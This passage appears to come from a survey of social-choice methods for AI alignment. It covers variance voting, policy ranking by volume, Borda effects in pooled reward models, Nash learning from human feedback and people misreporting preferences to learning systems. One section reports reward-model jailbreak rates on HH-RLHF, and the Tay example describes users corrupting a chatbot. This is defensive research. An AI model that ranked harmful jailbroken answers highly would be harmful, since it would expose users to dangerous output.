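Ecoffet and Lehman derive this formula from Nash voting. Suppose a theory's votes must match its preferences except for their scale and zero point, and a vote of size v uses v² of the theory's budget. The zero point that uses the least budget is then the average of the theory's values, and the largest scale the budget allows is inversely proportional to their standard deviation. The derivation assumes that the votes don't affect which states the agent visits, which is rarely true.

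The double trolley problem shows how the formula works in a single decision. Suppose four people are in danger and each theory has a credence of one half.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian reward | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Deontological reward | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average vote | −0.15 | 0.33 | −0.18 |

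The compromise wins, and it would still win with any credence in utilitarianism between 27% and 69%. A plain weighted sum would also choose to switch with these rewards and equal credences. If the deontological rewards were ten times larger, the weighted sum would choose to do nothing, but the votes in the table would stay the same.

In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, the number of people in danger varied between episodes, and the variance was an average over all episodes. The agent could therefore take the stakes into account, and it switched over a wider range of credences when more people were in danger.

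Once the variances are known, variance voting is fixed weighting in which each theory i has weight C_i/σ_i. As with maximin, these weights depend partly on the decision problem.

This can be circular, because the variances depend on the policy and the policy depends on the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally credible theories in which, under either policy, the theory outvoted at the first decision has a lower variance and therefore gets more weight. The agent then switches to the other policy, which gives the other theory more weight, so it switches back. Choosing between the two actions at random would end the cycle.

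Using the compromise policy to calculate Q_i also matters. In another test, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. Standard methods calculate each theory's Q_i as if that theory will control all later actions, including the push. Utilitarianism therefore votes strongly for the lie, but then loses the next vote. The agent has lied and saved nobody, which is worse for deontology than doing nothing and no better for utilitarianism. This outcome almost disappeared when each Q_i was based on what the agent would actually do next.

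All these tests used tiny grid worlds, with one training run for each version. Where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the result that looked most typical to them.

### The doomsday button and Arrow's theorem

Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent in the classic trolley problem a "doomsday" button that harms a huge number of people. Pressing it scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it is never the best action under either theory. Yet with the button available, variance voting led the agent to do nothing in many situations where it had previously diverted the trolley.

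The same thing happens in the double trolley example. The button raises utilitarianism's standard deviation from 1.2 to 129, but deontology's only from 1.7 to 3.9. As a result, utilitarianism's votes for the three original options become nearly equal, and the average votes become 0.26 for pushing, 0.64 for switching and 0.76 for doing nothing. The button also changes the winner from switching to doing nothing under range normalisation.

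A designer could delete any option that every theory ranks below another. But if a third theory with very small credence favored the button, the button would have to stay on the list. Nash voting isn't affected, because no theory needs to use votes against a button that nobody wants to press.

Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting rule for three or more options can meet all of these conditions, whatever the voters' preferences are:

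1. No single voter, fixed in advance, always decides the result.
2. If every voter prefers one option to another, the rule doesn't choose the other.
3. Adding or removing an option that the rule doesn't choose makes no difference to the result.

Majority voting can violate the third condition. Suppose the three people with the cyclical rankings use a tie-breaking rule that selects A. If B then becomes unavailable, two of the three prefer C to A, so the decision changes to C even though B was not going to be carried out.

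Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but knowing the strength of people's preferences doesn't solve the problem, according to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. No way of rescaling utilities can satisfy the second and third conditions without making one party a dictator. Rescaling over a whole year of decisions would make a single new button matter much less, but the choice between pushing and switching would still depend on how each theory rates options that aren't available that day.

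Variance voting satisfies the second condition but violates the third. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting violates the second and satisfies the third, but they have no proof.

Randomising avoids Arrow's theorem but has other drawbacks. The simplest method is to pick one theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and act on it. In the main example, this amounts to a coin toss between X and Y, which is worse for both people than Z. It also allows theories with very low credence to determine what the agent does. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours pressing the button and the agent draws a new theory at every step, the agent has a 63% chance of pressing the button within a thousand steps.

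### Ranking policies by volume

Ordinary voting rules need only each person's ranking of the options, so they don't require a common scale. But here the options are the agent's policies, and there are usually far too many to list. For example, an inspector responsible for five warehouses, each in one of three conditions, faces 3⁵ = 243 states. With six actions available in each state, there are 6²⁴³ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁸⁹.

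In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) rank policies by volume instead of by counting them. They describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state, and the possible descriptions form a polytope. A policy's rank for Alice is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies she likes no better than that one. This is the probability that the policy is at least as good for her as one drawn uniformly at random from the polytope.

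When the assistant has a single day, a policy consists of three probabilities, for X, Y and Z, and the polytope is a triangle. In the main example, the share of the triangle worth at most v to Alice is v²/60 for v up to 6. Z is worth 6 to her, so it beats 36/60, or 60%, of all policies. By symmetry, Bob's ranks for Z and the coin toss match Alice's.

| Policy | Ranks in main example (Alice, Bob) | Ranks in variant (Alice, Bob) |
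|---|---|---|
| X | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Y | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 42%, 42% | 58%, 58% |
| Z | 60%, 60% | 40%, 40% |

Multiplying Bob's rewards by ten changes none of these figures. Alamdari and colleagues' "max-quantile" rule selects the policy whose lowest rank is highest, which is Z in the main example and the coin toss in the variant. A version of the Borda rule, which adds up the ranks, selects the same policies.

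### What the method guarantees

There is always a policy that everybody likes at least as much as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies, however many people there are and whatever they want. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass has this property. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies exactly as good as the central one form such a cut, so at least 1/e of all policies are no better for that person.

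If the agent has ℓ combinations of state and action, the exact guarantee is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1). With three plans and a single state, this is 4/9, or 44%. No better general guarantee is possible, which is easiest to see if each of three people wants to avoid a different plan. Any policy gives at least one of those plans a probability of a third or more, and only 4/9 of policies are as bad as that for the person who dislikes it. (In Alamdari and colleagues' own example, each person instead wants a different plan. An equal mixture then beats 56% of policies for everyone, so that example doesn't reach the limit.)

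The guarantee is weak in itself because the central policy does not depend on what anyone wants. In the main example, that policy gives Alice and Bob 5.3 each, while Z gives them 6 each. The max-quantile rule maximizes the guarantee, which reaches 60% in this example.

Alamdari and colleagues also adapt the "proportional veto core", which lets any group of people veto a share of policies equal to its share of the population. Alice and Bob can each veto half. This excludes X, because Bob prefers almost every other policy to it. It also excludes Z in the variant, because Alice prefers 60% of all policies to it. To find a policy that survives, the method lets each person in turn remove the part of the polytope they like least, then picks the policy with the highest total reward from what remains. Because that final step adds up rewards, they first put the rewards on a common range.

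All these rules have a weakness, which is that volume depends on how the designer describes the agent's options. Suppose the assistant can carry out plan X in two ways, equally good for Alice and equally useless to Bob. If the designer lists them as separate actions, Z now beats only 36% of policies for Alice but 84% for Bob. Under the max-quantile rule, the assistant then chooses X about 27% of the time, so Alice gets 7.1 and Bob 4.4. The duplicate gives neither of them a better option, but it reduces Bob's reward by more than a quarter. It would not affect range normalisation, because Alice's best and worst plans are still worth the same to her.

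### Computation and the warehouse test

Several of these rules are practical to compute. Exact volumes are hard to calculate, but fast randomised methods estimate them well enough for an agent to find a nearly optimal max-quantile policy in a reasonable time. Other voting rules are harder. Finding the policy that the most people rank first is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, even for a good approximation. Finding the policy that the most people rank above a share α of the alternatives is also NP-hard if α is more than 7/8, though hardness has been proved only for the exact answer. Alamdari and colleagues handle these cases with standard optimisation software, which can often solve problems that are hard in theory.

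They tested the rules on the warehouse inspector, who can visit at most one site at each step. A neglected site can become risky and then have an incident. Each person cares about certain sites, and the experimenters multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a different random factor. The table gives averages over ten random versions of the problem. The Gini index measures inequality, where 0 is perfect equality. Nash welfare is a root of the Nash product, and higher is better. Both use returns rescaled so that each person's worst policy is worth 0 and their best is worth 1.

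| Rule | Gini, 5 people with one site each | Nash welfare, same 5 people | Gini, 10 people with random sites | Nash welfare, same 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Maximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum and maximin did badly, and with five people the sum gave almost no weight to one person. Max-quantile gave the most equal results, while Borda did slightly better on Nash welfare with ten people.

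However, the test favours the new rules, because the random factors were bound to distort the choices of any rule that compares raw rewards, and the scores use range-normalised returns. Alamdari and colleagues didn't include a rule that normalises the rewards before taking their sum or minimum. Such a rule would also be unaffected by the random factors and is much simpler to compute, so the experiment shows the benefit of removing arbitrary units but not of using volumes.

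Alamdari and colleagues say that their approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions. It also requires a complete model of the environment, and, like other reasonable voting rules, it probably gives people an incentive to misreport what they want.

### When one person has more at stake

Every method here that ignores units also ignores information that people would usually consider relevant. If Bob will lose his job unless the assistant finishes his work today, while Alice would merely like some help, Y may well be the right plan. Rescaling each day's rewards, or ranking policies by volume, treats this case the same as one where Bob's numbers are larger by accident.

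Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a common scale may be difficult but not impossible to find. Researchers could ask people to rate actions under several theories on a single scale, or ask what an uncertain agent should do in particular dilemmas and infer a scale from the answers. For instance, if most people think an assistant should help Bob keep his job even if Alice loses up to three days of help, that judgement implies a rate of exchange between their rewards. But this is a moral judgement, and Alice might reject it.

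## Reward models trained on pooled judgements

Developers of language models serve far more people than Alice and Bob. They usually pool comparisons from many people in one dataset and fit a single reward function to it, as if everyone had the same tastes. When people disagree, this amounts to a vote under the Borda rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that pooling has this effect even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

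### From comparisons to a reward

In each comparison, a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers then fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone picks response y over response z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the usual formula for noisy choices, with two options and β = 1. The fitted reward r is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable.

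If 80% of the recorded choices favour y over z, the best-fitting rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, because σ(ln 4) = 0.8. The gap is the same whether four people in five firmly prefer y or everyone mildly prefers y and picks it 80% of the time.

Training the language model on this reward can then amplify the majority's preference. If training works perfectly, the final model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(k · r), where k is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. Suppose the original model produced y and z equally often. At k = 1, the odds become 4 to 1, the same as the split in the data. At k = 5, they become 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and the model almost never produces z. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* calls this narrowing "preference collapse".

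### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled judgements ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen response, where comparing a response with itself counts as half a win. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any reward.

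1. At the best fit, a small change to r(y) can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives: the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all responses z equals the average share of people who prefer y to z.
2. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y.
3. The left-hand side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function is the same for every response and always increases with t. So a response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

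The equation in the first step goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Some developers replace each split of opinion with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The fit then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

If people make no mistakes, a response's Borda score is the share of responses that each person likes less than it, averaged across people. Like ranking policies by volume, this avoids the problem of incomparable units but doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose half the annotators have Alice's preferences over plans X, Y and Z and half have Bob's. Every plan wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same reward, whether Z is worth 6 or 4 to each person.

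Mistakes in the judgements restore some of the missing information. With β = 0.1, Z wins about 52% of its comparisons in the main example and 48% in the variant. The fitted reward therefore ranks Z first in the main example and last in the variant, as the sum does.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

This agreement with the sum fails when the groups differ in size. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help school students apply to university. The company asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

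Suppose leaving the information out is worth 1 more than including it to 80% of users, while including it is worth 10 more to the other 20%. Including it is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per user on average. But if everyone picks what they prefer, 80% of choices are for leaving it out, so the fitted reward is higher for leaving it out. The result would be the same if including it were worth 1,000 more to that 20%.

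With β = 1, the richer students choose to leave the information out only 73% of the time, and the poorer students almost never do. The overall rate is 58%, so the majority still wins. If the richer students' preference were worth only 0.25, the overall rate would fall to 45% and the chatbot would include the information. Mistakes therefore make weak preferences count for less, but they can't make a strong preference count for much more, because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time.

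Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Here it is the students' income, but it can also be the instructions annotators received, the day of the week, or whatever caused a mistake. They show that if hidden context shifts people's utilities in the same random way for every response, the fitted reward usually still ranks responses by average utility. In general, though, no method that turns anonymous, error-free comparisons into a single ranking can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data.

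Ignoring how strongly people feel can be reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The problem with pooled training is that nobody decides whether the minority with strong preferences is more like students who need a grant or more like fanatics.

### Near-copies and unanimous preferences

The Borda rule's ranking also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Suppose six people in ten prefer a short answer to a long one, so the short answer has the higher reward. Now add a second long answer that everyone likes slightly less than the first. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons against each long one. The first long answer wins 40% against the short one and 100% against the second long one, an average of 70%. The first long answer now has the highest reward, although most people still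 prefer the short one.

Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so this is a practical concern. Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The designer has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

Real reward models also have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they can't fit a separate reward to each response. Ge and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so the comparisons that most affect the overall fit can override a unanimous preference.

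### Methods that keep the disagreement visible

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, each response a has a mean score μ_a and a standard deviation s_a, and the probability that someone prefers a to b is

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. A designer can then score responses cautiously, by a low percentile of the spread, so that a response some people hate does badly even if its average is high.

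One weakness is that the formula treats the scores of a and b as independent, although one person judged both. Suppose an assistant works for two days. Doing X twice gives Alice 20 and Bob 0, while doing X and then Y gives each of them 10. A model that predicts separate spreads for X and Y shows that each pleases half the people, but not that they please different halves, so it can't distinguish the fair schedule from the unfair one. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism and proposes keeping a set of complete reward functions or policies instead, so that each can represent one group.

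Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL) treats every comparison as a separate objective. It starts with a pool of random candidates and puts the comparisons in a random order. It discards the candidates that get the first comparison wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on until one is left, skipping any comparison that all the remaining candidates get wrong. It repeats this with new orderings to fill a new pool, makes small random changes to the survivors, and starts again. When two comparisons conflict, the earlier one determines which candidates survive. Because the order varies, candidates that suit different groups can stay in the pool.

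In one test, an agent had to reach a goal through either of two doors, and two groups of simulated annotators preferred different doors. POPL found a policy for each group without group labels. Another method, which fine-tuned a standard policy many times, found policies that suited only one group. In tests with a simulated robot arm, where one group wanted speed and the other wanted gentle movements, POPL also tended to find better compromises than the other method. POPL still needs a few comparisons from a particular user to pick a policy for them.

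### The jailbreak tests

Both teams tested their methods on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged about half of its comparisons by which response was more helpful and the rest by which was less harmful. The reward models were trained on the mixture without labels for which standard applied, so the standard was hidden context.

The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agrees with raters about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt is more helpful, so guessing would score about 50%.

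| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, list of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |
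| POPL | Both | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, scored cautiously | Both | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Both distributional models, which predict a spread of rewards, had higher jailbreak rates than the standard one until the researchers scored responses by the 1st percentile. POPL did better without this cautious scoring and gained less from it, but its cautious version used the 10th percentile, so the cautious results aren't directly comparable.

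The spread of scores revealed that the combined data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in scores that came from the responses rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on both together.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The prompts date from 2023, POPL used a Llama 2 model from the same year, and the tests measured how reward models rank answers, not how a finished chatbot behaves. Being cautious was also easy in these tests, because a refusal is rarely the answer anyone finds harmful.

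Later work has moved towards sets of reward functions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues that fits a small set of weighted reward functions to match the observed split of opinion. If 80% of people prefer y to z, functions with 80% of the total weight should rank y above z. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method doesn't require sorting people into groups first.

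### Ignorance or disagreement

A wide spread of scores can mean that people disagree, that individuals are inconsistent, or that the model has seen too little data. Asking more questions can make up for too little data, but as with Alice and Bob, it can't resolve a disagreement.

Distributional preference learning is meant to capture hidden context, and the spread it estimates needn't shrink as data accumulates. But a model with little data can also get the spread wrong. If 80% of people prefer y to z, the formula above fits equally well with a difference in means of 0.84 and a combined standard deviation of 1, or with 8.4 and 10. This figure also doesn't show which of the two responses people disagree about. Only comparisons with other responses can narrow down these possibilities.

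Collecting more data helps distinguish uncertainty about people's preferences from real variation in their judgements. If five people out of ten prefer y, the true share could easily be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If 500 out of 1,000 do, it is probably between 47% and 53%. The larger sample removes most of the uncertainty about the share, but people are still evenly split. A developer without new data can train several models on different samples of the existing comparisons. The models need more data where their predictions differ, but where they all predict the same wide spread, the people or their choices vary.

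A developer can separate disagreement from indifference by asking each person the same question twice. If everyone is indifferent and picks at random, about half of them will give the same answer both times, whereas all of them will if half firmly prefer y and half firmly prefer z. This test fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it, so the second question should be a close variant of the first. How long someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

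The simplest remedy is to record the context of each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer who knows which comparisons were about helpfulness and which were about harm can train a separate reward model for each and decide openly how to combine them. Their method is for cases where nobody kept that record, or where annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

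### How much anonymous comparisons can cost

Distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for methods of training language models. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β.

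Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 10, and 4.8% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. When A is one of the two answers compared, the minority almost always chooses it, and the majority chooses the other answer slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so A wins half its comparisons, as does every other answer. If each person gives only one comparison, the data looks like coin tosses and no method can pick out A. Yet A's average utility is about 0.048, roughly five times the 0.0095 of each other answer.

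In general, if each person gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This limit is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10. It grows with β because people make fewer mistakes at higher β, so their comparisons give less information about how strongly they feel. With more comparisons per person, the same limit applies to a wide class of voting rules, including the Borda rule.

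### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Instead of a reward function, it uses the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. Two copies of the language model play a game in which each produces a response and scores when people prefer it. The goal of training is the game's equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other. With no penalty for moving away from the original model, this policy is the von Neumann winner, the lottery that can settle cyclical votes. In the example with the near-copies, it always gives the short answer, because 60% of people prefer that to either long one.

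Gölz and colleagues need only a short argument to bound its distortion. Let u be a person's utility from the Nash policy's response and v their utility from the response of the policy with the highest average utility. The curve σ has its steepest slope, ¼, at zero and flattens on either side, so for any u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Averaged over people and responses, the left side is the Nash policy's win rate against the best policy minus one half, which can't be negative. So the right side can't be negative either, and the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best policy's. At β = 10 that fraction is one fifth, which matches the unavoidable loss.

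The table gives the bounds for large β. These bounds also apply to Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, because it is equivalent to reward-based training in this setting.

| Method | Free to move away from the original model | Has to stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Reward-based training | Between about β and β²/4 | Exponential in β, or unlimited |

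The unlimited result applies when the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. The exponential result arises when most comparisons involve responses the language model will hardly ever give. Suppose β = 10, and 999 users in 1,000 value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the remaining user values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The original model almost never gives C, and the penalty keeps C rare, so the choice is effectively between A and B. On average, users value A about 100 times as much as B.

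If C appears thousands of times as often as A or B in the data, nearly every comparison involving A or B is against C. B wins 0.10% of its comparisons with C and A wins 0.06%, because of the one user who loves B. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, and training shifts the model towards B. Nash learning instead picks A, which beats B in 73% of direct comparisons. This dataset is extremely lopsided, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training can be when the comparisons come from the original model's own responses.

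The same problem affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. The ranking also depends on which pairs people compare, and Gölz and colleagues are concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

With two options, Nash learning follows the majority, as the Borda rule does, so the chatbot in the Pell Grant example still leaves the information out. The bounds also assume that everyone has the same β. If they don't, a person who merely chooses more consistently may seem to have more at stake, as in the earlier case where Bob got the whole day.

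### Different answers for different people

Better data can't remove the limit on how well a single policy serves users with conflicting preferences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, imagine two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of one half, while a policy given each user's type can achieve 1.

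Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) uses groups that the developer names in advance, such as age bands or levels of expertise. Training a separate policy for each group doesn't work when someone belongs to several, because they can receive only one response. GLHF instead keeps a candidate policy for every group and mixes the policies of the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, it updates the policies of all that user's groups. With enough data, the guarantee that Nash learning gives for the whole population holds for every group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response, and the penalty allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, the value at which there is no loss.

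In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues reported two tests. One used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. For the worst-off group, the table shows the value of the best single policy for that group divided by the value of the policy it got, so lower is better.

| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
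|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training (every option equally likely) | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that served everyone alike raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have been better off without training. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings and chose the groups after looking at a tenth of the data, partly to include groups with unusual tastes. The gains could be smaller if a developer picked groups without first looking at the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* raises a more general worry that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

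### Several users, one outcome

Giving each group its own policy works for a chatbot because Alice and Bob have separate conversations. It doesn't help a shared assistant with one free day, which still has to choose among X, Y and Z even if it knows exactly who Alice and Bob are and what they want.

Yang and colleagues' tests with several users come closer to this case, but the researchers supplied the priority rule. Without such a rule, an assistant has to rely on whatever it learned about conflicts in training. Ordinary comparisons are a poor guide to what would be fair to two users, because each annotator picks the response that they like better themselves. A developer could show annotators both users' requests and ask which response treats the users more fairly. The fitted reward would then be a Borda score of people's views about fairness, which may also conflict.

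## Principals who misreport their preferences

An assistant that learns what Alice and Bob want and then compromises gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it sets the heating halfway between the temperatures they ask for. Alice wants 18 degrees and Bob wants 22, so honest answers give 20. If Bob asks for 26, he gets the 22 he wants. Alice can bring it back to 20 by asking for 14, and Bob can then ask for 30. Each of them gains by moving the assistant's estimate past what they want, because the other person's answer pulls the result back.

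A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting.

### Bob understates plan Z

In the main example, suppose the assistant uses fixed weights of 0.52 for Bob and 0.48 for Alice. With honest reports, Z scores 6, Y scores 5.2 and X scores 4.8. If Bob says that Z is worth only 4 to him, its score falls to 0.48 × 6 + 0.52 × 4 = 4.96, and the assistant picks Y. Bob gets 10 instead of 6, and Alice gets nothing. Rescaling everyone's rewards to a common range wouldn't prevent this, because Bob can misreport Z without changing the highest or lowest reward he reports.

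Inferring Bob's rewards from his choices doesn't help either. Suppose the assistant thinks Z is equally likely to be worth 6 or 4 to him, and twice asks whether he would rather have Z or a coin toss between X and Y. If he picks the toss both times, the assistant's probability that Z is worth 6 falls to 0.12 (with β = 1), and it switches to Y. An honest Bob who values Z at 6 would give those two answers only 7% of the time.

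A maximin assistant limits what Bob can gain by lying. If he says that Z is worth 4.1 to him, the assistant chooses Z 84% of the time and Y otherwise, which really gives him 6.6 and Alice 5.0. If he reports a value below 4, it tosses a coin between X and Y, and he gets only 5. The same happens if he and Alice both say 4.1, so each gets 1 less than if both had been honest.

### Gibbard's theorems

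The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that nearly every method of collective choice has this problem. A strategy is dominant if it is best for a person whatever the others do, and a method is "straightforward" if everyone always has a dominant strategy. In 1973 he showed that a straightforward method that doesn't use chance must either let one fixed person decide or allow only two outcomes. In 1978 he showed that a straightforward method that does use chance must be a lottery over methods that allow only two outcomes and methods in which one person chooses from a fixed menu of lotteries.

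For example, the assistant could toss a coin to decide whether Alice or Bob picks the plan. Neither has a reason to lie, but the winner will pick X or Y, which gives each of them 5 on average instead of the 6 they would get from Z.

Fickinger and colleagues apply both theorems to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations. In effect, the demonstrations are votes on how the robot will behave. The theorems apply if people care only, or almost only, about what the robot does afterwards.

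A designer can try to escape such results in three familiar ways: by relying on people's preferences having a simple shape, by charging people for their influence, or by hoping that a successful lie is too hard to compute. In a second paper, from December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues set aside the first because rewards for real tasks can have many separate peaks, and the second because no money changes hands in their setting. They also reject the third, showing that a successful lie is easy to compute.

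### Misleading a robot by demonstration

Their target is a common kind of inverse reinforcement learning called feature matching. The robot pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for a single reward function whose policy would produce the same average features. Write φ_j for the features of person j's demonstration and F for the feature expectations of Bob's ideal policy. With N people, Bob wants the average demonstration to match F, so he aims for

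φ_Bob = N · F − Σ φ_j,

where the sum runs over everyone else. With only Alice and Bob, this is twice his ideal minus her demonstration. If no possible behaviour has exactly these features, he looks for the closest one.

Checking every possible demonstration would take far too long, because four possible moves at each of 40 steps give about 10²⁴ sequences. Fickinger and colleagues instead solve for the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Features are weighted sums of these probabilities. The rules of the environment are linear equations, since the probability of being in a state must equal the total probability of having moved there. Finding the closest match is therefore a least-squares problem with linear constraints. Standard methods solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

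They tested this in July 2020 on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. The second person's weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about the third, the solver's recommended demonstration for the second was dishonest. The second person's best choice depended on who else was demonstrating, as Gibbard's theorems predict.

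The July paper describes the solver as a heuristic, while the December paper describes it as computing a best response. The July description seems more accurate, because the demonstration with the closest features needn't give Bob the highest return. If the robot just reproduced the average features, Bob would have no reason to lie, because his return would be the average of what the demonstrations are worth to him, and he would raise it most by demonstrating his real favourite. Lying can help him because the robot maximises the reward it has inferred, so a small change in the inferred weights can switch its whole policy.

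### Demonstrations with consequences

Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. Suppose Bob has to live with the results of his own demonstration, and maximises

c × (his reward from the demonstration) + (his expected reward from the robot's later behaviour).

If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, Bob loses at least c by demonstrating dishonestly and gains at most M, so honesty is dominant when c > M. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, the condition is c > M/γ, where γ is the least he can lose by demonstrating something other than his favourite. The paper defines M and γ for single steps, but a robot that acts for many steps can reward Bob at each one, so the argument works only if M and γ refer to whole courses of behaviour. In the main example, M is 10 and Bob loses 4 by demonstrating Z instead of Y, so c has to be above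 2.5.

One way to raise c is to ask for more demonstrations. The July paper considers a robot that lets each person choose an option T times, counts their most frequent choice as their vote, and carries out the winning option once. To change his vote, Bob has to lie about half the time. If no reward exceeds C and everyone values their favourite option over their second choice by more than ε, honest voting is a dominant strategy when T > 2C/ε. With C = 10 and ε = 4, that takes more than five rounds. But Bob has much more to gain from misleading an assistant that learns for a week and then works for years, so extra demonstrations help least where automation is most useful. In the gridworld, the strategic demonstrator had a reason to be honest only when c was above 100.

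Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. That is plausible, though people at work also have reasons to hide what they want.

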